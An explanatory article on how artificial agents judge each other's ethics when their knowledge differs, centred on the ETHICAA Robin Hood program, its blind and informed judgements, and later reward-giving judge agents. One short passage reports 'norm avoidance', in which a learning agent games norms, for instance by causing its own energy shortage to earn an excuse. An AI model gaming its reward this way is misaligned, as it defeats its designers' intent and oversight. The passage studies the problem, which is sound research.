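# Whether agents can reliably judge each other's ethics when they hold different knowledge

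## What does it mean for one agent to judge another's ethics?

One agent judges another's ethics when it decides whether the other acted well. Either agent may be a person or a computer program. Philosophers have long studied such judgements between people. Since the mid-2010s, some computer scientists have also tried to build programs that make them, because programs increasingly deal with other programs that have different goals and rules. The difficulty is much the same in both settings: a judge works from its own beliefs about the situation and its own idea of good conduct, and the agent it judges may have acted on different ones.

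*Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) presents a logic program in which every character is an artificial agent. In one case, Little John gives money to Peter, and Robin Hood learns of it. Robin Hood is the judge and Little John is the judged agent. Robin Hood thinks it is good to give to the poor, but he believes Peter is rich, so he concludes that Little John acted badly. Little John believes Peter is poor. If Robin Hood uses Little John's beliefs but keeps his own morals, he reaches the opposite verdict. The paper never states outright that Robin Hood believes Peter is rich, but this follows from the program's output, where Robin Hood wants to steal from Peter, and he wants to steal only from the rich.

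### Agents and what they know

*A roadmap towards ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2015) collects the standard definitions of "agent". The loosest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. That arguably includes a thermostat, so the definition is too broad for a discussion of judging ethics. The agents that matter here are what the roadmap calls cognitive agents. A cognitive agent has a model of its surroundings and a model of what its actions would change, and it reasons with both to choose what to do. Reactive agents have neither model and respond to events with ready-made behaviours.

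The usual model of a cognitive agent is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true of the world, desires are the states of affairs it would like to bring about, and intentions are the desires it has committed to pursuing. For example, Little John believes that Peter is poor and desires to give to the poor, so he intends to give Peter money. An agent should change a belief that doesn't match the world, but when a desire is unsatisfied, it tries to change the world instead.

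*Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) traces this picture to 1987 work by two philosophers, Michael Bratman and Daniel Dennett. Bratman described practical reasoning, or reasoning about what to do, in which an agent weighs considerations for and against its options in light of what it cares about and believes. Dennett described the intentional stance, which means predicting what a thing will do by attributing beliefs and desires to it. For example, we can predict that a bird will take off because it has noticed a cat, without knowing the physics of its wings. A judge takes the same stance towards the agent it judges.

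For a program, a belief is only a statement stored in its knowledge base. Robin Hood's knowledge base contains facts about the other characters (Paul is poor, Prince John is rich and a noble), desires, such as the desire to court Marian, and a description of each action. Giving, for instance, requires that the giver not be poor, and it makes the recipient rich and the giver poor. This is a crude model of giving, but it is enough for the example. The rest holds his moral views.

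Philosophers normally reserve "knowledge" for beliefs that are at least true, but in this setting the word also covers mistaken beliefs. Robin Hood can "know" that Peter is rich while Little John "knows" that he is poor, though they cannot both be right. This looser usage is common in computer science, where a knowledge base can contain many mistakes. *Building ethical collectives* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2018) follows it when dividing what an ethical agent knows into contextual, goodness and rightness knowledge.

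Contextual knowledge is the agent's beliefs about the situation together with its desires. Robin Hood and Little John differ in their contextual knowledge, which includes Robin Hood's belief that Peter is rich and Little John's desire to give to the poor.

Goodness knowledge consists of an agent's moral values and its moral rules about which actions are good or bad. Philosophers call this a theory of the good. For example, generosity is a value, and giving to a poor person supports it. A moral rule rates an act in a given situation as, for example, moral or immoral. In the 2018 version of the story, Robin Hood has four such rules: it is immoral to tax the poor, immoral to steal from them, moral to give to them, and not moral to give to anyone else. Little John has the same four. Because every rule depends on who is poor, the two can give opposite ratings to a gift to Peter just because they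 disagree about whether he is poor. To an outsider, this looks like a disagreement about ethics. An observer who thinks every gift is good, whoever receives it, would have different goodness knowledge. He could agree with Robin Hood that Peter is rich and still approve of the gift.

Rightness knowledge, which philosophers call a theory of the right, consists of ethical principles and a ranking of them. An agent uses it to decide what to do after weighing its morals, its desires and what is possible. An example from the reports of the difference between good and right is a starving orphan who takes an apple from a supermarket. Stealing is bad by most people's moral rules, but some philosophers consider this theft acceptable.

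In the same 2018 version, Robin Hood's only principle is that an action is right if and only if it is possible, the agent desires it, and at least one moral rule rates it as moral. Suppose Little John believes that Peter is poor and that giving to the poor is good. He gives Peter money, though he would much rather keep it. The gift is not right under Robin Hood's principle, because Little John doesn't desire to give, but it is right under a principle that requires only duty. Two judges could therefore agree on everything about Peter, and agree that giving is good, but still disagree about whether the gift is right.

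To judge another agent this way, a judge needs a theory of mind, the ability to represent what another agent believes, wants and values. The formal judgement process keeps each kind of knowledge separate, so a judge can replace one kind without changing the others.

### Why agents need such verdicts

An agent that never met another would need ethics only for its own conduct. Cointe and colleagues argue that an agent may also need to judge other agents' ethics to decide whether to collaborate with them or punish them.

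Boissier and colleagues point out in the roadmap that a single agent can perceive and do only so much, so it has to collaborate by delegating tasks to others, sometimes along with permissions or authority. Delegating also transfers some of the moral risk. If Robin Hood sends Little John to distribute a chest of gold, he should first judge whether Little John gives to the right people. An agent may even hold that delegating to a partner known for bad conduct is itself unethical, whatever the outcome.

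More generally, agents have the same need when they decide whom to trust. In the 2018 report, Boissier and colleagues treat trust as a disposition to cooperate, which an agent can use to decide whether to delegate or to share resources and information. They focus mainly on open systems, where agents come and go and many don't know each other. Such systems tend to have heterogeneous populations, whose members differ in beliefs, values or principles. One of their examples is a trading program that follows the rules of responsible investment but cannot tell whether the programs it trades with do too. How ethical a fund is depends on the values of whoever assesses it, whereas anyone can measure its financial return.

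Sanctioning or excluding an agent also requires a judgment of its ethics. A hospital might open certain patient records only to agents that comply with the medical code. In the Sherwood version, the Sheriff of Nottingham gathers the agents who think stealing is immoral into an organisation called the Soldiers, whose job is to enforce that rule on everyone. The Soldiers would condemn Robin Hood and Little John, who rob only the rich, even though the two have broken none of their own moral rules.

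Mistakes in either direction are harmful. In the 2018 report, Little John shares all of Robin Hood's moral rules and all of his desires except the wish to court Marian. If Robin Hood refuses to work with him because of Peter, he loses about the best partner he could find over a question of fact that a short conversation might have settled. Judging can also be judged, since an agent may think it wrong to judge another on very few observations, such as a single gift.

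### Where the question comes from

People have judged each other across differences of belief for as long as there have been people, so the question is old in one sense. In the form used here, with a judge that can exchange its own beliefs, morals or principles for those of another agent, it comes from a French research project called ETHICAA. ETHICAA's *French National Research Agency Funding* page dates the start to 2 January 2014 and names Grégory Bonnet, of the GREYC laboratory in Caen, as coordinator. The agency contributed 993,788 euros, according to ANR's *ETHICs and Autonomous Agents*, which lists among the project's concerns ethical conflicts inside one agent, between an agent and the system it belongs to, between an agent and its human operator, and between several agents. (The two pages disagree about the length of the project, 55 months against 48.)

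The team deliberately chose "ethics" over "morality". Following the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, ETHICAA describes morality as a set of binding rules that measure actions against transcendent values, and ethics as a set of optional rules that assess what people do by the way of living it implies. If the rules are optional, two competent agents can follow different ones, which raises the problem of how one can judge the other.

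The team presented *Dealing With Ethical Conflicts In Autonomous Agents And Multi-Agent Systems* (Belloni, Berger and colleagues, 2015) at a workshop in Austin, Texas, in January 2015. Later that year, *De l'intérêt de l'éthique collective pour les systèmes multi-agents* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2015) discussed, in French, why multi-agent systems, groups of agents that interact in a shared environment, could use a collective ethics. The same three researchers published the Robin Hood paper in 2016. They objected that earlier designers had given ethics to one agent at a time and had often treated every other agent as part of the environment. Some existing agents could justify their own decisions by explicit norms, but the three knew of none that reasoned explicitly about the ethics of others. At least one later work, *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, took up the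 idea. It describes judging agents, built partly on the ETHICAA platform, whose judgments serve as rewards for other agents.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

Whether agents can judge each other reliably depends on what "reliably" means. The word has at least four meanings that are easy to confuse: the same judge gives the same verdict when given the same case again (repeatability), different judges agree, the verdict is correct by some stated standard, or the judge correctly identifies why the other agent acted as it did (diagnosis).

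Robin Hood's judgments can be repeatable without being correct or matching Little John's, and he can misunderstand why the two of them disagree. Suppose that Peter used to be rich but lost everything last week, and Robin Hood hasn't heard. He will condemn a gift to Peter every time he is asked, because his knowledge base hasn't changed. Little John has seen Peter's empty larder and approves of the gift. By the standard that a gift is good when the recipient really is poor, Robin Hood is wrong. If he explains the gift by supposing that Little John wants to flatter the rich, he also mistakes the effect of better information for bad values.

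The other meanings also differ from one another. Will Scarlet, who has heard the same outdated news, agrees with Robin Hood completely, but their agreement adds no evidence about Peter because both rely on the same mistake. The observer who approves of every gift reaches the right verdict, again judged by Peter's actual poverty, but he would have approved equally of a gift to Prince John. If he assumes Little John is just as indifferent to who receives the money, his diagnosis of Little John is wrong even though his verdict is right.

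Correctness is the hardest of the four to define, because it has no meaning until someone states the standard. Cointe and colleagues state that a verdict is always relative to the beliefs, morals and principles used to reach it. Suppose that Peter really is rich and Little John has made an honest mistake. The money went to the wrong man, but Little John acted well given what he believed. Two judges may understand his mistake perfectly and still disagree about whether to judge him by the facts or by his beliefs. That is a moral question, which more information about Peter can't settle.

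A judge that checks another agent's acts only against its own ethics can tell which acts conform, but, as Boissier and colleagues observe in the 2018 report, it cannot tell why an act failed. The two agents may have read the situation differently, or they may hold different theories of the good or of the right. The judge would call the act unethical in each case, but the sensible response depends on the cause. If Robin Hood and Little John hold different beliefs about Peter, they can compare what they know, and Robin Hood may turn out to be the one who is wrong. If Little John really does think it good to enrich the rich, discussing Peter's finances won't help, and Robin Hood should keep him away from the gold. If they differ only over grudging gifts, they can probably work together for years without noticing the disagreement.

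An approving verdict leaves the same uncertainty. The roadmap mentions that an observer can mistake a simple automaton for a reasoning agent because of how it behaves. An agent that gave money to whoever stood nearest would also have given it to Peter if he had been the nearest.

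## How does an agent compute a verdict on another agent?

Robin Hood judges Little John with the same procedure he uses to decide what to do himself. Cointe and colleagues call this procedure the ethical judgement process. It starts from the state of the world and ends with a set of rightful actions. An agent deciding for itself picks an action from the set, and an agent judging another checks whether the other's action is in it. The verdict therefore depends mostly on how the judge arrives at the set.

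### From the situation to the right action

The process has four steps: awareness, evaluation, goodness and rightness. In the awareness step, the agent turns the state of the world into beliefs and desires. (The Robin Hood program skips this step, because its authors wrote the beliefs in by hand.)

In the evaluation step, before making any moral judgment, the agent works out which actions it could do and which it would like to do. It stores each action as a set of conditions and a set of consequences. An action is feasible if the agent's beliefs satisfy the conditions, and desirable if the agent wants either the action itself or something the action brings about. For example, Prince John wants to be rich, and a gift makes its recipient rich, so he would like people to give him things.

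The goodness step uses two kinds of statement, value supports and moral rules. A value support has the form ⟨⟨a, w⟩, v⟩, meaning that doing action a in situation w promotes the moral value v. For generosity, a is giving to someone and w is the belief that this person is poor. One value can have several supports. Honesty might be supported both by not saying what you disbelieve and by telling people what you believe when they believe something else.

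A moral rule has the form ⟨w, o, m⟩, which means that in situation w, the action or value o has the moral rating m. "Killing a human is immoral" rates an action. "Being honest with a liar is quite good" rates a value, so it applies to every act that counts as honest under the agent's value supports. The names of the values and the available ratings come from the ontology, a vocabulary that all the agents share. The ratings might be just "good" and "evil", or numbers.

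This format can express quite different moralities. Someone who cares mainly about character can write a few general rules about values, a professional body can write many specific rules about acts, and a consequentialist can write rules about the states that acts lead to. The goodness step doesn't depend on what is feasible or what the agent wants, so giving to Paul is still moral for an agent who has nothing to give.

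The rightness step applies the agent's ethical principles. Each principle is a function that returns true or false for an action, given the agent's beliefs, desires, moral rules and values. Principles often disagree, so the agent ranks them. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023) describes the ranking as a series of filters. The agent discards the actions that fail its highest-ranked principle, then applies the next principle to the remaining actions, and repeats this until one action remains.

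### The killer at the door

Cointe and colleagues illustrate the rightness step with a case that the philosopher Benjamin Constant used against Immanuel Kant. A fugitive is hiding in a host's house. A killer arrives, asks where the fugitive is, and threatens to kill the host if he doesn't cooperate. The host has two moral rules, to prevent murders and not to lie, and he wants to avoid trouble with the killer. He can tell the truth, lie, or refuse to answer.

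The host has three principles for judging actions. The first accepts any possible action that at least one moral rule or desire supports. The second rejects any action that at least one moral rule forbids. The third is the doctrine of double effect, which comes from Thomas Aquinas. It allows an act with a bad side effect under four conditions: the act itself is good or morally neutral, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect isn't the means to the good one, and the reason for acting is serious enough to justify the harm.

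| Action | Some rule or desire favours it | No rule forbids it | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Lie | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Refuse to answer | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The host ranks double effect first, the ban on breaking rules second, and the permissive principle last. Double effect rules out lying. Telling the truth passes double effect but is ruled out next because it breaks the rule about preventing murders. Refusing to answer is therefore the rightful action.

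Refusal satisfies every principle, and telling the truth satisfies every principle that lying does, so the order would be refusal, truth, lie however the host ranked his principles. The ranking matters only if the host stops at his top principle and doesn't use the others to break ties. Truth and refusal are then both rightful, which Cointe and colleagues call a dilemma.

Telling the killer the truth passes double effect, which is also odd. Cointe and colleagues don't show how they applied the four conditions. Perhaps they reasoned that truth-telling is good in itself, that the host doesn't intend the fugitive's death, and that saving his own life is a serious enough reason. Many people would dispute the last claim. If the host can't refuse to answer, perhaps because the killer would treat silence as an answer, then under the current table he should give the fugitive up. If truth-telling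 failed double effect instead, its row would be identical to the row for lying, and the process couldn't choose between them. The procedure is mechanical once the cells are filled in, but two judges with the same principles could fill them in differently.

### Turning the process on someone else

To judge another agent, the judge runs the same steps and checks whether the other agent's action is in the resulting sets. The action is moral if it is in the set of moral actions and rightful if it is in the set of rightful actions, and it can be in only one of them. The kinds of judgement differ in whose knowledge the judge uses.

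In a blind judgement, the judge knows nothing about the judged agent except what it did, and uses its own knowledge throughout. This is all a judge can do if the other agent can't or won't communicate.

In a partially informed judgement, the judge replaces some of its own knowledge with the judged agent's. Cointe and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the judge knows the other agent's beliefs, desires and known actions, it can apply its own ethics to that agent's situation. If it knows the other's theory of the good, it can judge the act by the other's moral rules. Their example is judging a physician by the medical code, which imposes duties that the judge doesn't have. If it knows the other's theory of the right, it can see how the other weighs morals against desires. An agent can also use this knowledge to guess how the other will judge its own conduct.

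In a fully informed judgement, the judge replaces all its own knowledge, including its ethics, with the judged agent's. It can then reproduce that agent's reasoning and check whether the agent followed its own ethics. Prince John would pass this test of consistency if he taxed the poor and sincerely believed that doing so was good and right.

The Robin Hood program computes all three kinds of verdict on Little John's gift to Peter. In Robin Hood's knowledge base, Paul is the only poor man. The program tests eleven actions against Robin Hood's six ranked principles. No action satisfies his first principle, which requires an action to be possible, desirable and moral, because in this version of the story he has no particular wish to give. Only giving to Paul satisfies his second principle. That makes it the only rightful action, so the blind verdict on Little John's gift to Peter is "unethical".

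Next, Robin Hood borrows only Little John's beliefs, according to which Peter is poor and Paul is rich. Under these beliefs, the right act is giving to Peter instead of Paul, so the verdict changes to "ethical". Borrowing beliefs can also turn approval into disapproval. If Little John had given to Paul, Robin Hood would have approved when judging blindly but disapproved after borrowing his beliefs, because Little John would have been giving to a man he thought was rich.

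In ANR's 2018 report, Friar Tuck considers all stealing immoral, while Little John objects only to stealing from the poor. Their moral rules are otherwise the same. Suppose that Little John robs Prince John, who they both know is rich, and that both accept any act that no moral rule makes immoral, a principle from Bonnet's (2023) lecture slides, *Introduction to ethics in artificial agents*. Tuck's blind verdict is that the robbery was wrong. Borrowing Little John's beliefs doesn't change the verdict, because Tuck already shares them. If he borrows Little John's moral rules, however, nothing forbids the robbery and he has to accept it.

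Their verdicts on each other aren't symmetrical. Tuck never steals, so he never steals from the poor, and Little John will never catch him breaking Little John's rules. Little John therefore approves of Tuck while Tuck condemns him, though neither is mistaken about any fact. The verdict also depends on the principle used. If an act needs at least one moral rule in its favour to be right, as in the 2018 version of Robin Hood, then robbing Prince John isn't right even by Little John's standards, because he has no rule that robbing the rich is moral.

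### Eight combinations

Contextual, goodness and rightness knowledge can each come from the judge or from the judged agent, which gives eight combinations. Cointe and colleagues name five and allow for the other three, since they mention that a judge who knows one kind may or may not share the rest.

Suppose that Robin Hood and Little John differ on everything. Robin Hood believes Peter is rich, thinks only gifts to the poor are moral, and accepts an act as right only if it is moral and the agent wants to do it. Little John believes Peter is poor, thinks every gift is moral, and asks only that an act be moral. He gives Peter the money reluctantly. (Robin Hood has no wish to give to a rich man either, so nobody in this example wants to make the gift.)

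| Beliefs and desires | Moral values and rules | Principles and ranking | Kind of judgement | Is the gift right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood's | Robin Hood's | Robin Hood's | Blind | No |
| Little John's | Robin Hood's | Robin Hood's | Partially informed (situation) | No |
| Robin Hood's | Little John's | Robin Hood's | Partially informed (theory of the good) | No |
| Robin Hood's | Robin Hood's | Little John's | Partially informed (theory of the right) | No |
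| Little John's | Little John's | Robin Hood's | Partially informed (situation and good) | No |
| Little John's | Robin Hood's | Little John's | Partially informed (situation and right) | Yes |
| Robin Hood's | Little John's | Little John's | Partially informed (good and right) | Yes |
| Little John's | Little John's | Little John's | Fully informed | Yes |

Robin Hood's verdict stays the same if he replaces his beliefs, morals or principles with Little John's one at a time, but it changes if he replaces his principles together with either of the other two. As long as he requires a giver to want to give, he will not judge the gift moral, whatever he believes about Peter. Once he drops that requirement, he will judge it moral if he also accepts either that Peter is poor or that every gift is moral. Testing only one kind of knowledge at a time could lead him to conclude that none of the differences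 mattered, so a judge who wants to know why it disagrees with another agent has to test combinations too.

### How the program decides that someone is unethical

The Robin Hood program makes some choices that the general model doesn't require, and they make its judge rather harsh.

Robin Hood judges Little John ethical only if Little John did something that ranks first on Robin Hood's own list, which in this run means giving to Paul. He would judge Little John equally unethical for staying at home, giving money to Marian, or robbing Prince John, even though Robin Hood would like to rob Prince John himself. Most people think many acts are acceptable without being the best available, but the program has no such middle category.

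The list also contains only actions that Robin Hood himself could take. He can't give money to himself, so a gift to Robin Hood isn't on it, and he would have to condemn anyone who gave him one. The one principle that Cointe and colleagues print in full requires an action to be possible for the agent applying it. If their other principles do too, a judge who is poor would condemn every gift, because the program only lets agents who aren't poor give.

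The judge's ignorance makes this worse. One rule in the program labels an agent ethical when its act matches the judge's list, and another labels it unethical whenever the program can't prove that it is ethical. Cointe and colleagues wrote the program in Answer Set Programming, a logic language with two kinds of "not". One means that the program can prove a statement false, and the other means only that it can't prove the statement true. The rule for "unethical" uses the second kind. So a Robin Hood who doesn't know whether Peter is rich or poor judges Little John unethical, just as a Robin Hood who knows that Peter is rich does, because neither can show that the gift was right.

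This would be easy to fix. The program already uses the stronger "not" elsewhere, for example to conclude that taxing Paul is definitely not moral. A judge could reserve "unethical" for acts it can show to be wrong and return "unknown" for the rest. The paper's formal definition is also more careful than the code. Under that definition, the judge concludes only that the other agent didn't choose an action the judge considers rightful, which is true even when the judge is badly informed.

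The program is too lenient in one respect. Its rules attach the label to the agent rather than the act, and one match is enough. If Robin Hood's knowledge base recorded that Little John had given to Paul on Monday and robbed him on Tuesday, the gift would make Little John ethical despite the robbery. The example contains only one act, so the problem doesn't arise. In ANR's later report, judges keep a running score over many acts, called an ethical image. The leniency matters little in a proof of concept meant to show that the model runs, but it would matter a great deal in a program that decided whom to exclude from a group.

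### What the model leaves out

Cointe and colleagues assume that all agents share one ontology, and leave agents with different ontologies for later work. But even a shared ontology guarantees only that agents use the same words. Each agent has its own value supports, so Robin Hood can count only gifts to the poor as generous while Little John counts every gift. If both hold the rule "generosity is moral", they mean different things by it. A judge that uses another agent's moral rules must also use its value supports, or it will misread the rules.

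The model also has no degrees of desire, capability or rightness. Robin Hood can't conclude that giving to Peter was slightly misguided and that robbing Paul would have been much worse, because the process determines only whether an action is in the rightful set, and neither is. For the same reason, he can't measure how far Little John's ethics are from his own. Cointe and colleagues wanted to add such a measure later. They also thought their ethical principles needed more precise definitions to capture what philosophers have proposed.

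For simplicity, they treat a behaviour as a single action with short-term effects. If a plan begins with a theft and ends with a gift, an agent would have to judge each action separately.

The most important omission is how the judge gets the other agent's knowledge. Cointe and colleagues mention common knowledge, communication and inference as possibilities but leave all three outside the paper's scope. In the program, Robin Hood has access to Little John's beliefs because the programmers supplied them. The change from "unethical" to "ethical" therefore shows what a judge could do with correct information about another agent, but not whether it could obtain that information from the other's behaviour.

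### Later versions and uses

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier soon applied their process to finance. In *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, trading agents on a simulated stock market use it to choose their own trades. One of the agents' values is the environment, which has several subvalues, including promoting renewable energy and fighting climate change. Trading shares in a nuclear power producer counts against the first but in favour of the second. Two traders could therefore agree that the company runs nuclear plants and that protecting the environment is good, but disagree about buying its shares because they have different ideas of what protecting the environment involves.

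*Ethical judgment in the decision process of a BDI agent*, a journal version of the model by Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, includes a proof of concept in JaCaMo, a platform for programming groups of agents. The model had changed by 2023. In Bonnet's slides, value supports and moral rules can mention the consequences of an action, and the ratings include "highly moral" as well as "moral". In one of his examples, any action that lifts an agent out of poverty promotes generosity. By this definition, an employer who hires a poor man at a decent wage is being generous, whatever his motive.

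*A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior* (Chaput, Duval and colleagues, 2021) uses judging agents in a new way, to teach other agents. The judged agents learn by reinforcement, which means they try actions, receive a number as a reward, and adjust their behaviour to get higher rewards. A formula normally produces the reward, but here it comes from a group of judging agents, each representing one moral value.

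In *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, the learners are buildings in a simulated neighbourhood that shares electricity. The smaller version has 20 households, five offices and a school. At each step, a building decides, among other things, how much energy to consume, store and buy. The four judges represent security of supply, affordability, inclusiveness and environmental sustainability.

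These judges use only the goodness step of the 2016 process. They don't need to work out what is feasible, because the learner has already acted, and they have no ethical principles. Each judge rates every component of an action as moral, immoral or neutral. For example, buying at most 100 watts from the national grid supports the grid's autonomy, and buying more goes against it. The judge's score is the number of moral ratings divided by the total number of moral and immoral ratings, and the learner's reward is the average score over all judges. Suppose one judge rates three components as moral, neutral and neutral, and another rates them as immoral, immoral and moral. The first judge's score is 1/(1+0) = 1, the second's is 1/(1+2) = 1/3, and the reward is 2/3.

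Here, a component that no rule covers is rated neutral, so the learner isn't penalised, as Little John was, when the judge has no opinion. If every rating is neutral, the judge's score is 0.5. An action with equal numbers of moral and immoral ratings also scores 0.5, so the learner can't tell from the score whether the judge has no opinion or its ratings are evenly split.

The judges see the same observations as the learner but don't know how it chose its action, so the judgement is partially informed. Each judge applies its own moral rules to the learner's beliefs about the situation. A fully informed judgement wouldn't make much sense in this setting, because a learner that only maximises its reward has no moral rules for the judge to use.

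With only one judge active, the learners scored close to 1 for affordability and for security of supply, but about 0.5 for inclusiveness. These scores are the average rewards from the judges, so they measure how well the learners satisfied the judges, not whether the judges' rules were good. Chaput and colleagues also report that the learners adapted when the rules changed over time, which is useful if the designers later find a mistake in the rules.

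Fixed thresholds don't reward partial improvement. If the limit is 10% above average consumption, a building that cuts its excess from 20% to 12% gets no credit and so has no reason to continue. The verdicts in the Robin Hood example also lack degrees of rightness, but degrees matter more when an agent is learning.

A second type of judge in the same work, called AJAR, uses arguments that attack one another. Suppose the argument in a building's favour is that it didn't consume too much. The fact that it consumed more than average attacks that argument. But if the building had been short of energy for several steps, that fact attacks the attack, and the original argument stands again. The judge discards arguments that don't apply to the current situation or that lose to an attack, and bases the reward on the remaining arguments for and against the building. This lets the judge accept an excuse,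 but it requires more information, including data about all the other buildings, so better judgements mean giving up some privacy. Learners scored above 0.9 with AJAR judges in every setting, but this doesn't show that AJAR's judgements were better, because the two types of judge compute rewards differently.

Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), extends AJAR, which he had worked on as a student. The learner is Pinocchio, who will do anything for a reward, and a set of advisors plays Jiminy Cricket. The advisors represent different stakeholders, who may disagree, and argue about whether a norm applies in the current context. Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts the arguments from data, since writing them by hand is laborious, especially when an exception has its own exceptions.

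The thesis describes a problem it calls norm avoidance, in which a learner games the norms instead of following them as the designer intended. Any judge that accepts excuses is vulnerable to this. If a recent shortage excuses high consumption, a building might learn to cause its own shortages. A judge that looks only at the current situation would accept the excuse every time.

Some recent judges don't reason with explicit rules. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026), each agent is a language model that judges another's conduct over the previous turn. The prompt gives the judge its own moral leaning, its relationships, and a record of the other agent's actions and the judge's perceptions of them. It includes nothing about what the other agent believed or valued, so this is close to a blind judgement. The judge must label its attitude as approving, condemning or corrective,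 and cannot answer that it doesn't know enough.

*Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) also uses Answer Set Programming to model the killer at the door. Its version comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, set in the Spanish Civil War. Pablo's captors want to know where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes Ramon is at his family's house, but Ramon is at the cemetery. In the paper's simplified retelling, Pablo lies twice. He first says Ramon is in Madrid, which is false and protects Ramon. He then says Ramon is at the cemetery, which he also believes is false, and the captors find Ramon there and kill him.

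The 2016 process couldn't represent this fully in one run, because after the awareness step it uses only beliefs, either the judge's or the judged agent's. Icard and colleagues store Pablo's beliefs and the facts separately, so they can evaluate what he said against both. They assume Pablo can't stay silent. A strict ethics of duty then forbids everything he could say, since the truth would enable a murder and a lie is dishonest. Constant's position, that honesty is a duty with exceptions, permits both lies, as does a consequentialism that judges by the results Pablo expected. A consequentialism that judges by the actual results permits the lie about Madrid and forbids the lie about the cemetery, although Pablo told both with the same beliefs and for the same reason.

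## Whose standards should count, and does ignorance excuse?

A judge that can apply another agent's beliefs and morals still has to decide whether it should. The obvious choices are its own ethics, the judged agent's ethics, or a code that both accept, such as medical ethics when both are physicians. These standards often lead to different judgments of the same act.

### Three yardsticks, four people

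Suppose Robin Hood thinks it is wrong to take money from the poor and also wrong to give money to the rich. His band's code has one rule, which forbids taking money from the poor. Assume that everyone accepts any act their own rules don't forbid, and that Robin Hood knows who is really poor.

He judges four people. Little John shares his values but robs a weaver who is wearing a borrowed coat, because he falsely believes the man is a rich merchant. Friar Tuck has true beliefs but different values. He thinks all stealing is wrong, so he returns a stolen purse to its owner, who he knows is rich. Will Scarlet believes he should give away everything he doesn't need, but he keeps a shilling for wine. Prince John taxes the poor, knows they are poor, and sincerely thinks taxing them is good.

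| Person and act | By Robin Hood's ethics | By the person's own ethics | By the band's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little John robs a poor man he thinks is rich | Wrong | Acceptable | Wrong |
| Friar Tuck returns a purse to a rich man | Wrong | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Will Scarlet keeps a shilling | Acceptable | Wrong | Acceptable |
| Prince John taxes the poor | Wrong | Acceptable | Wrong, if the code binds him |

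Little John and Prince John get the same verdicts, although one made an honest mistake and the other is cruel. This happens because beliefs and morals change together in the table. Robin Hood's ethics and the code are applied to the facts, while each person's own ethics is applied to what that person believed. Robin Hood can tell the two men apart if he keeps his own morals and adopts only their beliefs. Little John thought he was robbing a rich man, which Robin Hood allows. Prince John's beliefs don't excuse him, because he knew whom he was taxing.

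Prince John passes when judged by his own ethics because a fully informed judgement tests consistency, not goodness. Will Scarlet is probably the most generous of the four, yet he is the only one who fails. An agent could therefore improve its record on this test by lowering its standards, and in this example an agent with no moral rules could never fail. The test is still useful for prediction, because if Prince John always acts on his principles, Robin Hood knows how he will treat the next village.

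Judging by Robin Hood's own ethics avoids this problem but makes the verdict depend on who is judging. Tuck would find nothing wrong with the purse but would object to most of what Robin Hood has done.

### Codes that both agents accept

A shared code seems to settle whose standards should count without either agent imposing its ethics on the other. In the 2018 ETHICAA report, Boissier and colleagues define a collective ethics as a set of moral rules and ethical principles that guides agents in choosing joint actions, in temporary coalitions or stable organisations. An organisation can write its ethics down, or the ethics can come from merging those of its members. The merging can follow an explicit procedure or emerge as the members deal with each other. For example, the Merry Men might publish their rules, or Friar Tuck might have to work them out from what Robin Hood and Little John have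 in common.

Professional codes are usually lists of duties. The 2017 report by Boissier and colleagues connects them with deontological ethics, in which an agent is ethical if and only if it respects the obligations and permissions that apply to its situation. A list of duties suits a judge who knows little about the other agent. An outsider can often check whether a physician obtained consent, but checking whether she was wise or kind is much harder.

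The band's code doesn't forbid Tuck from returning the purse, because its only rule is about the poor. A longer code would cover more acts, but it would also give more people a reason not to sign. Prince John never signed, so the band can accuse him of breaking a rule he rejects, but not of breaking his word. Agreement also doesn't make a code good. A gang could agree unanimously to rob every traveller without giving the travellers a say.

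Joining a group can also leave an agent with two ethics. Suppose Tuck joins the Merry Men while still believing that all stealing is wrong. The 2018 report considers several responses. Tuck could make an exception to his rule while he is with the band, set his own ethics aside for a time, or stick to work that both ethics allow, such as giving to the poor. The band could also change its ethics as new members arrive. None of these is obviously right, and a judge who doesn't know which one applies can't tell whether Tuck is following the band's code, his own or both.

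The Sheriff of Nottingham may think worse of Tuck on hearing that he has joined Robin Hood's band, without having seen him do anything new. This change of opinion is reasonable if membership is good evidence of what Tuck does, but if Tuck only hands out alms, the Sheriff has judged him for other people's robberies.

### Agent relativism and appraiser relativism

Philosophers have argued about the first two yardsticks in debates over moral relativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, last revised in June 2026) describes relativism about moral judgements as the view that their truth or justification depends on the traditions, convictions or practices of a group of people, rather than being absolute. The relevant standards are those of the people making the judgement according to appraiser relativism, and those of the people being judged according to agent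 relativism. The encyclopedia calls appraiser relativism the more common position.

A judge can use their own standards or those of the person they are judging without being a relativist. Robin Hood may apply his own ethics to Prince John because he thinks they are simply correct, and he may also check whether Prince John kept to his own principles, to learn what sort of man the prince is. Relativists make the stronger claim that once we have said which standards we are using, no further question remains about whether Prince John's tax was really wrong.

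The philosopher David Lyons asked whether ethical relativism is coherent. MIT OpenCourseWare's *My Notes on Lyons, "Ethical Relativism and the Problem of Incoherence"* (2009) illustrates his worry with three women. Alice judges that Claudia's abortion was wrong, and Barbara judges that it wasn't. If each judgement fits the norms of the judge's own group, both are valid under appraiser relativism, which looks like a contradiction. Agent relativism avoids this because only the norms of Claudia's group count. But the contradiction can return if Claudia belongs to two groups with different norms, as Friar Tuck does as both a churchman and an outlaw.

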